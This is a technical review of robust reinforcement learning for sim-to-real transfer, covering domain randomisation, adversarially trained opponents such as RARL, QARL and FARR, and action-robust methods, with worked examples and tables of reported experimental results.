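Peng and colleagues set their randomisation ranges by hand. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* describes calibration as the usual first step, in which engineers match the simulator to the real machine as closely as they can so that the random variants around it are likely to include one that behaves like the machine. Engineers still have to decide how wide each range should be, and several methods reduce the guesswork.

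Automatic domain randomisation, used in the 2019 Rubik's cube work, starts with little variation and widens the ranges as the agent improves, so that an untrained policy doesn't face the full range at once. But the agent's performance in the simulator doesn't indicate what the real machine's parameters are, so the ranges may widen in directions irrelevant to the real machine.

Active methods search for a useful distribution of simulator settings. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) describes one such method, BayRn, which uses Bayesian optimisation. BayRn treats the return on the real machine as an unknown function of the training distribution, tests a few distributions with real trials, and uses the results to choose the next one.

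Other methods fit the distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the real machine. SimOpt, from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), alternates between training and real trials. According to the summary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), it shifts the distribution after each round so that the policy behaves in the simulator as it did in reality. Every round requires running an unfinished policy on the hardware, which can be unsafe.

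Offline domain randomisation avoids this by using only data that already exist. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, formulate it as choosing the distribution ρ that maximises

Σ log E[P_μ(s′|s,a)], with μ drawn from ρ,

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. A distribution scores well if its simulators, on average, give a high probability to what really happened. The method DROPO fits both the centre and the spread of ρ in this way. Fickinger and colleagues report that it transferred better on standard benchmarks than hand-set uniform ranges and two other offline methods.

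### What the theory guarantees

Theorists measure transfer by the gap between the best possible return on the real machine and the trained policy's return on it. Suppose there are M simulators, each equally likely in training, that the real machine is exactly one of them, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory.

The trained policy has the highest average return over the M equally likely simulators. Another policy could spend the start of each episode identifying the simulator and then act optimally. If that policy loses C on average relative to the best possible return on each simulator, the trained policy loses at most C on average. The loss on each simulator cannot be negative, so the trained policy loses at most M × C on any single simulator, including the one that matches the real machine.

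*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* proved bounds on the gap, and Fickinger and colleagues give them in a tightened form. For M simulators and episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most of order M³ log(MH) if the simulators are separated, meaning that the agent can tell them apart by their transitions. Longer episodes add very little to the gap, because the agent stops making mistakes once it knows which simulator it is in. A memoryless agent cannot work this out, so if it faces one icy ledge after another with a fall probability of 0.20, it loses 2 at every crossing. If the simulators are not separated, the bound is of order √(M³H log(MH)), which still grows more slowly than H.

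These bounds are too loose to certify an actual robot. With M = 10 simulators and H = 1,000 steps, M³ log(MH) is about 9,200, ignoring constant factors, but the agent can lose at most 1,000. With 100,000 steps, the figure is about 13,800, which is informative because the agent could lose up to 100,000. The bounds also apply only to a finite number of simulators, whereas friction and mass vary continuously.

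For offline randomisation, Fickinger and colleagues proved that the fitted distribution converges to the true settings as the dataset grows. The proof requires that the true settings lie in the simulator's family, that the settings have known limits, and that every recorded transition has a positive probability under every candidate distribution. It also requires identifiability, which means that only a distribution concentrated entirely on the true settings reproduces the real transition law.

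Identifiability fails in the ledge example because the probability of a fall in a single recorded crossing depends only on the average of ρ. A distribution spread evenly from 0 to 0.10 fits the data as well as certainty that ρ is 0.05, and recording more crossings will not distinguish the two. When identifiability holds, the spread of the fitted distribution shrinks to zero with unlimited data, so offline randomisation reduces to measuring the machine.

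### Robot experiments in 2026

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. In most of the experiments, it learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as ringing a bell or stacking bowls. The table shows success on the real robot, averaged over the tasks.

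| Varied in the demonstrations | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance. Distracting objects made almost no difference on their own, although they had been essential for Tobin and colleagues. The results may differ because the newer model builds on networks already trained on large image collections.

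Jin and colleagues also compared redrawing the randomised settings every episode with redrawing them every frame. Redrawing every frame raised real-world success by about 6 points on average for camera position and for background, and by less than 1 point for lighting. Their policy acts on the current image alone, so it doesn't need the scene to stay constant within an episode. Redrawing every frame might hurt a recurrent policy, which would have no constant conditions to identify.

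A separate experiment replaced the part of the model that outputs actions, then added reinforcement learning in the simulator. The average real-world success rate was 5.6% after imitation alone, 33.4% after reinforcement learning without randomisation, and 42.8% with it. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, probably because an agent that learns by trial and error has to recover from its own mistakes, which provides variety even in a fixed simulator. The extra training may also have helped, since the imitation policy was not given an equal amount in any comparison.

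Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, used reinforcement learning to train one controller to swing up a pendulum on a motorised cart and another to balance it. Because the model of the cart was accurate, the balancing controller transferred without randomisation and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. Xu and Tran tried several versions of the swing-up controller on the hardware, and only one worked, usually taking 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum up. That version was trained with three motor parameters varied by 5%. Versions trained with four parameters, or all of them, varied by 10% failed.

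There were few tests, and the versions differed in the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and how quickly they widened, so the cause of the failures is unclear. Performance in the simulator was also a poor predictor of performance on the real cart. A controller trained without randomisation got the pendulum up in 82 of 100 simulated episodes with heavy disturbances, but never came close to doing so on the real cart.

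### Timid policies and missing physics

A common objection to randomising over wide ranges is that the resulting policy is acceptable throughout the range but not good at any point in it. Rizvi and Tomar tested this on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulator in place of the real machine. The pendulum in the second simulator had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, but the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Returns were negative, so values closer to zero were better.

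Training in a simulator set to the wrong guess gave a return of −771. Randomising both settings between 0.3 and 3.0, a range that contained the true values, gave −749, a difference well within chance variation. Measuring the target system for ten episodes and training at the estimated settings gave −344. Adding a range of 50% around the estimate lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Randomisation without measurement helped only when the initial guess was much further off.

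The result supports measuring first, but the conditions favoured measurement because only two settings were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the target exactly. The policy, trained with standard SAC, acted on the current state alone and so could not identify the pendulum it was controlling. Rizvi and Tomar add that the wide ranges may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps they allowed. The experiment therefore shows that wide ranges can worsen a memoryless policy's performance, but not how much of that loss a recurrent policy would avoid.

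A second objection is that randomising a simulator's settings can't cover an effect that the simulator doesn't model. Xu and Tran's first swing-up controller switched the motor so violently that the cart slipped and its plastic wheel broke in about two seconds. Their simulated cart had no wheel that could slip or break, so varying its mass would not have revealed the danger. They solved the problem with a filter that smooths the motor commands. Another remedy is a more realistic simulator. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic images and physics both improved success on the real machine, though the gain from better images levelled off.

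Random forces can stand in for some effects the simulator leaves out, since drag or an impact also pushes the machine off course. Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Valassakis and colleagues in which policies trained with this simple method did about as well as policies that adapt during use. A learned adversary can instead choose the forces to do the most harm.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether randomised training helps with disturbances it leaves out, using language models that call external software tools. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on requests with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, and compared it with a model given the same reinforcement learning from the same base, but on clean requests. The model with randomised training scored 46.3% on perturbed tasks, compared with 40.4% for the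 other, while their scores on clean tasks were nearly equal, at 64.3% and 63.8%. Its training included no failures while a tool was running, such as timeouts, but these failures reduced its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the model trained on clean requests. It gave up less often after an error and tried another call, although many of those calls were wrong. The tests covered only single requests, so they do not show whether the benefit lasts through longer tasks, where errors can accumulate.

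## What does training against a destabilising opponent achieve?

Random forces in a simulator push the agent in all directions, and most do little harm. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto and colleagues instead let a second learner, the adversary, choose the forces. During training, the adversary pushes on the body of the agent learning the task, called the protagonist, and receives more reward the worse the protagonist does. Many later methods are designed to fix problems with RARL's training.

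### Why a force can stand in for a modelling error

Suppose the simulator assumes a cart has a mass of 1 kg, but the real cart has a mass of 1.5 kg. A push of 6 newtons accelerates the real cart at 4 m/s² and the simulated cart at 6 m/s². If something pushes back on the simulated cart with 2 newtons, it also accelerates at 4 m/s². More generally, a body with extra mass Δm and acceleration a moves like the simulated body with an extra force of −Δm × a. Extra friction also acts as an extra force, directed against the motion.

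An adversary that can apply up to 2 newtons in either direction can therefore imitate the heavier cart and any other error that amounts to 2 newtons or less. The protagonist will do at least as well under any of these errors as it does against the most damaging of the adversary's forces.

This argument covers only errors that the allowed forces can reproduce. In the Hopper task, RARL's adversary pushes on the foot, but Pinto and colleagues tested the policy with a different torso mass. A force on the foot cannot generally reproduce the effect of a change in torso mass, so the argument doesn't guarantee success in that test.

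### A zero-sum game with alternating updates

At every step, both learners observe the state. The protagonist chooses an action while the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator computes the next state from both. If the protagonist receives reward r, the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. Its solution is

max over μ of min over ν of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where μ is the protagonist's policy and ν is the adversary's.

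The designer decides where the adversary's forces act and how strong they can be. For example, the adversary pushes on the feet of the two-legged Walker2d, and on the torso and feet of HalfCheetah. If the maximum strength is zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues compare raising the maximum to lowering the level α in CVaR, because both make training concentrate on worse outcomes.

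The protagonist and adversary take turns training. One trains for a number of iterations while the other's policy stays fixed, starting with the protagonist. Each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because a fixed opponent is part of the environment. RARL uses TRPO to train both.

The adversary can learn to apply subtle forces. When a cart is moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, since the cart could slow down.

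### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, each from a different random start. The table gives the nominal return of the best policy from each method.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

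RARL had the higher average nominal return over all 50 policies on every task except the pendulum, where the methods tied. The two methods' best Hopper policies were about equally good, so RARL's higher average there came from fewer poor runs.

The RARL and TRPO policies trained at one mass and friction setting and were tested at others. RARL policies kept more of their return than TRPO policies when the mass changed, and TRPO's return fell sharply when the friction changed. When both changed at once, RARL did better on Hopper and HalfCheetah for most combinations. It also did better when a new adversary trained against each finished policy, as one would expect because RARL trains against an adversary.

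The only baseline was TRPO trained without perturbation. The experiments therefore show that training with an adversary can be better than training in an unchanging simulator, but not that a learned adversary is better than random forces or randomised physics.

### Overfitting to one opponent

Alternating updates may never converge to a solution. Suppose the gorge from the ledge example has two ledges, one on the left and one on the right. Before the agent arrives, an adversary ices one of them, and the agent cannot see which. As before, an icy ledge is worth 4, a normal ledge 8.5 and the long route 6.

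If the adversary ices the left ledge, the protagonist learns to go right. The adversary then ices the right ledge, the protagonist switches to the left, and the cycle can continue forever. The protagonist appears to do well at the end of each of its turns, with a return of 8.5, but its return falls to 4 when the adversary responds.

The game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Both players choose a side by tossing a coin. The protagonist then averages 6.25 whatever the adversary does, slightly more than it gets from the long route. Training restricted to one fixed choice per player cannot find this equilibrium.

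In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in which a robot has to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall when the wind stops. Giving the adversary a standard random policy helps little, because the policy draws forces from a bell curve, so the wind either has a predictable direction or averages out to zero. Such a policy cannot represent a strong, steady wind that may come from either side.

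Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes, and the adversaries differ only because of their initial networks and chance during training. They alter the protagonist's actions instead of pushing on its body.

Vinitsky and colleagues then paired protagonists with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary scored well against their own and far worse against the others. Those trained against three generally performed well against all of them. The table shows average returns over ten seeds in eight further tests, which changed the friction of individual body parts.

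| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Randomised mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries instead of one helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant but worst on HalfCheetah, where the policy favoured low friction over everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomisation did best on HalfCheetah's mass and friction tests too. Populations needed no such adjustment, but results on Hopper tended to decline beyond three adversaries, perhaps because each adversary had less experience to learn from.

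It is not clear why populations help. They may approximate the random mixture that the equilibrium requires, or they may just be more likely to include a strong adversary. In a separate Hopper test with changed mass and friction, training with one adversary gave a return 7% lower than training with none. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better in 2017 because its designers had carefully chosen where the forces acted.

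### Searching for a mixture of policies

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Training with Langevin Dynamics*, search for mixed equilibria directly. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every gradient step, which keeps the network's parameters moving. Over time the parameters produce many policies, good ones more often than bad. In the two-ledge game, the learner can keep switching between left and right. The noise can also move it out of a poor local solution.

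Later comparisons are less encouraging. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) found that the Langevin method improved returns more than RARL under changed physics, but did worse against a newly trained adversary. In tests reported in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it scored below RARL against such an adversary on all four tasks. On the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart, it averaged 238 and RARL averaged 498. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing competing methods, who may have tuned their own more carefully.

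### Instability in a linear system

Cycling is not the only way in which alternating updates can fail. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study linear-quadratic control, in which the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. In their example, the state x is a single number that the protagonist should keep near zero:

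x_new = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The protagonist chooses u and the adversary chooses w. The protagonist tries to minimise the total of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term charges the adversary for using force. With the policies u = −Kx and w = −Lx, the dynamics become

x_new = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) x.

The system is stable if the multiplier in brackets lies between −1 and 1. An equilibrium exists at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, where the multiplier is 0.36.

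Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable. Training the adversary then raises L, and at L = 2.47 the multiplier reaches 1 and x no longer shrinks. At that point, the adversary's penalty for using force is about 12.6x² per step, but the protagonist's cost is about 22.2x². The adversary therefore has a net gain at every step, and its total gain grows without limit as the multiplier approaches 1. Its training drives the system into instability, however small the update steps are.

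A better starting point does not solve the problem by itself. At K = −6.6, the adversary's best response, L = −2.56, has a finite payoff. But if L stays fixed while the protagonist trains, the protagonist moves K towards −2.9, where the multiplier again reaches 1. The adversary's penalties count in the protagonist's favour and here exceed the protagonist's own penalties, so the protagonist gains by letting x grow. This works only because the adversary cannot respond during the protagonist's turn.

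Zhang and colleagues proved that two conditions restore stability. First, the initial policy must be robustly stabilising, meaning that the system stays stable and the payoff stays finite even under the adversary's best response. In the example, this requires K to lie between about −6.66 and −4.95, so −4.6 is just outside. Second, the protagonist must take only one small step at a time, with the adversary training to its best response before the next. If the steps are small enough, every new K is also robustly stabilising, and training converges to the equilibrium. The drawback is that each protagonist update requires a complete round of adversary training.

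In the published reviews of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reviewer noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. RARL also caps the adversary's force, whereas the example only penalises it, so payoffs in RARL cannot grow without limit in this way. The example therefore shows a risk of alternating updates but does not explain any particular failure on Hopper or Walker2d.

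### Opponents that leave nothing to learn

Solving the game perfectly is no use if the adversary always wins. If the adversary could guarantee a fall on every route past the gorge, every policy would return −20, and the protagonist would have no basis for preferring one route to another. Pinto and colleagues had already warned that very strong forces make learning unstable. Zhai, Luo and colleagues add in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. They constrain the adversary so that the system stays stable during training.

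A simpler remedy is to let the protagonist practise alone first. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained braking and cruise-control policies for cars and found that learning was slower if the adversary interfered too early. They therefore introduced it only after a period of ordinary training. Their adversary is a search procedure that looks for ways the car in front could make the policy break a safety rule, such as a rule against collisions. In tests, the resulting policies broke the rules less often than policies trained with a learned adversary or with none.

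### Opponents that improve gradually

QARL (quantal adversarial reinforcement learning), the method of Reddi and colleagues, starts with an adversary that acts at random and gradually makes it more rational. A temperature α controls how rational it is. The adversary chooses a force f with probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s,f)/α),

where Q is the protagonist's expected return after that force. In the two-ledge game, suppose the protagonist goes left 80% of the time. Its return is then 4.9 if the left ledge is icy and 7.6 if the right one is. At α = 27, the adversary ices the left ledge 52% of the time, which is almost random. At α = 2.7 it does so 73% of the time, and at α = 0.27 almost always. Small changes in the protagonist's policy therefore no longer make the adversary switch sides completely, as long as α is not too close to zero.

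QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a distribution that it moves towards zero during training, which gradually makes the adversary more dangerous. Each move must be small and must keep the protagonist's estimated return above a set threshold.

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. The table gives the change in return relative to SAC trained without an adversary. In the first column, the adversarially trained policies face a new adversary that has trained against them. In the second, there is no adversary, but properties such as mass and friction change.

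| Method | New adversary | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised on an automatic schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The automatic force schedule is much like QARL's but raises the adversary's strength instead of its rationality. Its poor result suggests that gradually increasing the difficulty does not by itself explain QARL's advantage. In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in a side wind. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and could withstand forces four times as strong as those in training, whereas the one trained with RARL never learned to reach the goal.

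### Ruling out impossible conditions

QARL's adversary eventually becomes fully rational, so the designer still has to set a sensible limit on its forces. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) replaces that limit with a minimum return λ. A condition is feasible if some policy could earn at least λ under it. The paper's method, FARR, heavily penalises the adversary for choosing an infeasible condition.

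A small platform surrounded by lava illustrates the problem. The adversary hides a goal, and the protagonist loses 1 point for every step until it finds the goal, up to 20 steps. If it enters the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. If the adversary always hides the goal in the lava, the protagonist does best to jump in immediately, because it would lose 20 points searching the platform. It then performs badly when the goal is somewhere it could reach. With λ = −10, FARR penalises the adversary for hiding the goal in the lava, and the protagonist learns to search.

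Lanier and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with an adversary that chose the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso. Some of its choices made the tasks virtually impossible. Ordinary worst-case training failed on all three tasks, while FARR learned policies with a good worst-case return over the feasible conditions. Domain randomisation matched FARR in only some cases, such as Hopper with the highest of three values of λ.

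All the adversarial methods in this comparison used a solver that builds up populations of policies for both players and computes a mixture of them, so ordinary worst-case training failed because of its objective rather than because of alternating updates. FARR requires a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy for each condition to check whether that condition is feasible. It also draws new conditions at random instead of learning them, which becomes impractical when there are many settings to vary. With FARR, the designer no longer has to limit the forces but must know what return to expect in the real environment.

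### Easing off near a fall

An adversary can also waste training time by pushing a robot that is already falling. RACER, a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues, changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) measures how close the robot is to failure. For example, R(s) increases as the torso drops below a certain height. The added term means the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. It also lowers the adversary's reward in states near failure, which gives the adversary an incentive to push less there.

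RACER also changes how both players estimate values. SAC trains two estimates of Q and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high. Adversarial forces can make the two differ widely. If they are 100 and 60, SAC uses 60 even if the true value is closer to 80. RACER therefore adds a penalty on the squared difference between them, scaled by their typical size.

Wu and colleagues added both changes to QARL and trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five seeds.

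| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but with five seeds its lead over the next-best method is at most about one and a half standard errors. QARL shows no clear advantage over RARL here, unlike in the results on 15 tasks. RACER also has the highest average returns under changed physics.

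The evidence for the penalty on disagreement is weaker still. On all four tasks, a weight of 0.001 gave a lower mean return than no penalty, while weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 gave higher ones. A dip at only the middle value has no obvious explanation, so differences between seeds may be as large as the effect of the penalty.

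## What if the action carried out is not the one chosen?

RARL's adversary pushes on the robot's body. Faults can also occur between the policy and the motors. A worn gearbox may deliver less torque than the controller asks for, or an intruder may alter the command on its way. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor define two models of such faults. In both, the adversary's perturbation budget is a number α between 0 and 1.

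### Takeovers and constant interference

In the probabilistic model, the adversary takes over at each step with probability α and carries out an action of its own. Otherwise the agent's action goes through unchanged. If π is the agent's policy and ν the adversary's, the probability that the environment carries out action a is

(1 − α) π(a|s) + α ν(a|s).

In the noisy model, the adversary interferes at every step, but only partly. The environment carries out the weighted mix

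(1 − α) a + α b,

where a is the agent's action and b is the adversary's. This requires actions that can be averaged, such as torques or steering angles.

Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees left, the adversary chooses 30 degrees right, and α is 0.1. In the probabilistic model, the wheels turn 10 degrees left nine times out of ten and 30 degrees right the tenth time. In the noisy model, they always turn 6 degrees left. The average angle is the same in both, but a single sharp right turn in the probabilistic model may put the car in a ditch. Tessler and colleagues link the probabilistic model to abrupt events, such as someone pushing a robot, and the noisy model to lasting errors, such as a wrong mass in the simulator.

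### When the agent should act at random

The probabilistic model always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The robust value of a state obeys

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s,a) + α min over b of Q(s,b),

where Q already includes the effect of later takeovers. The agent's choice matters only when its action goes through, so it can ignore what the adversary would do at this step and pick the action with the highest Q. Choosing at random would only mix in worse actions.

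In the noisy model the two actions combine, so an adversary can counter a predictable agent. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a task that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.25, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, the executed action is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, its average reward is 0.5625 + 0.0625b², where b is the adversary's action. The adversary's best choice is then b = 0, which leaves the agent 0.5625. As with s-rectangular sets, randomizing helps only if the adversary has to choose before it sees the result of the toss.

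### The matching uncertainty set

The probabilistic model is a special case of the robust MDP. After action a in state s, the uncertainty set contains every law of the form

(1 − α) P(s′|s,a) + α P(s′|s,ν),

where P(s′|s,ν) is the law that results when the adversary acts, and the reward changes in the same way. The adversary can choose separately in each state, so the set is rectangular and robust planning works.

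Every law in the set is within a total-variation distance of α from the nominal one, but the set is smaller than a ball of that radius because the adversary can move probability only to outcomes that one of the agent's own actions could cause. For example, a total-variation ball could include a lightning strike even if none of the agent's actions could cause one, but this set could not. The designer has to specify only α instead of ranges for masses and friction, but the guarantee doesn't cover faults whose effects the agent's own actions could not produce.

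### Takeovers on the ledge

Suppose a takeover on the ledge always causes a fall, and the long route is unaffected. With one chance of a takeover per crossing, the short route is worth

(1 − α) × 8.5 + α × (−20) = 8.5 − 28.5α.

The short route's return drops below 6 once α passes about 0.088. At α = 0.1 it is 5.65, so the agent should take the long route. The adversary might also take over at the fork and send the agent onto the ledge. That lowers the robust return from 6 to about 5.97, but the long route is still the better choice.

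Because α is the probability of a takeover at each step, the adversary gets more chances in longer tasks. If the crossing takes ten steps and a takeover at any of them causes a fall, the agent should avoid the ledge once α exceeds about 0.009.

### Policy iteration and its deep version

Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic model by repeating two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best response, as in RARL.
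2. Find the action with the lowest Q in each state, and move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards it.

Each round multiplies the bound on the distance from the optimal robust value by 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the factor is 0.9, so the bound halves in about 7 rounds. With η = 0.1, halving takes about 69 rounds, although smaller steps are probably less sensitive to estimation errors. Unlike RARL's alternating updates, this procedure cannot cycle. The value starts too high, because the adversary is not yet at its most damaging, and never rises as it approaches the optimal robust value. Step 2 is harder in the noisy model because it requires solving a small game over random policies in every state.

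The deep version, AR-DDPG (action-robust DDPG), adds an adversary network to DDPG. One critic estimates Q for the agent and adversary combined. In the probabilistic model, its training target is

r + γ[(1 − α) Q(s′,a′) + α Q(s′,b′)],

where a′ and b′ are the actions the two networks would choose in the next state. In the noisy model, the target is r + γQ(s′, (1 − α)a′ + αb′). The agent takes several gradient steps for each one the adversary takes. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks. Both networks are also deterministic, so in the noisy model AR-DDPG cannot find a random policy even where one would be best.

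### The MuJoCo experiments of 2019

Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper. They tried α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with 2 to 20 agent updates per adversary update and three exploration schemes. They trained each combination with five random seeds and tested each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, using body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but its performance showed no clear pattern as α varied, and small changes in the settings could alter it radically.

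They then set α to 0.1 for both versions and tested them on other MuJoCo tasks, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or changing the mass. Neither version was best on every task, but both beat plain DDPG on most of them, even without disturbances. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, perhaps because the settings came from Hopper or because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

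To find out why performance improved even without disturbance, they had the agent collect its training data without the adversary but kept the robust training targets. The noisy version kept most of its gain, but the probabilistic version also needed takeovers during training. On Hopper, the probabilistic version also beat DDPG without added exploration noise, so takeovers probably help partly by bringing the agent into states it would not otherwise visit. Random takeovers might do the same, but the only baseline was plain DDPG, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain depends on an adversary.

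### How much data takeovers cost

In tasks with a finite number of states, preparing for takeovers need not require much more data than ordinary learning. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARRLC, an algorithm that keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of Q. The agent picks the action with the highest optimistic value, but with a fixed probability a simulated adversary takes over and picks the action with the lowest pessimistic value. With high probability, the policy's robust return and the best achievable robust return both lie between the two estimates, so the gap between them limits how far the policy can be from optimal.

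For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ARRLC comes within a small Δ of the optimal robust return after on the order of SAH³/Δ² episodes, ignoring logarithms. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a lower bound of the same order. General algorithms for two-player games have bounds larger by a factor of A or H². Liu and colleagues also give a version that does not estimate the transition law, but its bound is of order SAH⁵/Δ², which at H = 100 is 10,000 times as many episodes. The lower bound comes from the case without takeovers, so it does not show whether learning takes fewer episodes when takeovers are frequent.

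ARRLC was tested on Cliff Walking, a grid of 4 by 12 squares where the agent must get from one end of a cliff to the other. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path passes through ten squares at the edge. If an adversary takes over each move with probability 0.2 and always steps towards the cliff, the agent gets past all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the agent walks one row further from the cliff, a single takeover moves it to the edge, where it still has a chance to step away.

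ARRLC was trained with a takeover probability of 0.2. In tests with random or fixed adversarial actions, it generally scored much higher than a similar non-robust algorithm on both Cliff Walking and an inverted pendulum. It also learned faster than an earlier robust method. The fixed adversary always made the same move, such as a push of 0.5 newtons to the left, so it was weaker than the worst-case adversary in the theory.

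### Finding the worst perturbation without training an adversary

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without a second learner. Their adversary may add a perturbation δ of at most ε to each component of the action. A robust critic learns from the target

r + γ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ),

and the algorithm finds δ by following the critic's gradient downhill. This requires extra computation but no extra experience. With an exact minimum, repeating the update converges to the policy's return against its worst adversary. Gradient search may miss that minimum, in which case the critic is too optimistic.

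A separate critic estimates the nominal return, and a weight ω sets how much each critic influences the policy update. If their gradients conflict, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Nie and colleagues combined the method with PPO and with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and report that it improved robustness to several kinds of action perturbation without reducing nominal performance.

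### Retraining against a targeted attack

An attacker may want to steer an agent to a particular goal, not only lower its return. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to do this to a simulated robot by perturbing its actions. An adversary that observed only the robot's actions and the distance to the adversary's goal did better than one that also received the robot's sensor readings. On the simpler of two navigation tasks, the first reached its goal 11.1 times per episode and the second 6.2 times.

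Lee and colleagues then tried three ways of training a defence. Training the agent and adversary together from scratch failed, as did training a new agent against a trained adversary. Only fine-tuning a trained agent against a trained adversary worked. The table shows the average number of goals that initially vulnerable agents reached per episode.

| Agent | Own goals, no attack | Own goals, under attack | Adversary's goals, under attack |
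|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 11.5 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| After retraining | 9.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

On average, retraining cut the adversary's successes by 44% and reduced the agents' performance when not under attack by 18%. Results varied by seed, and three of the five agents also resisted newly trained adversaries while the other two remained vulnerable.

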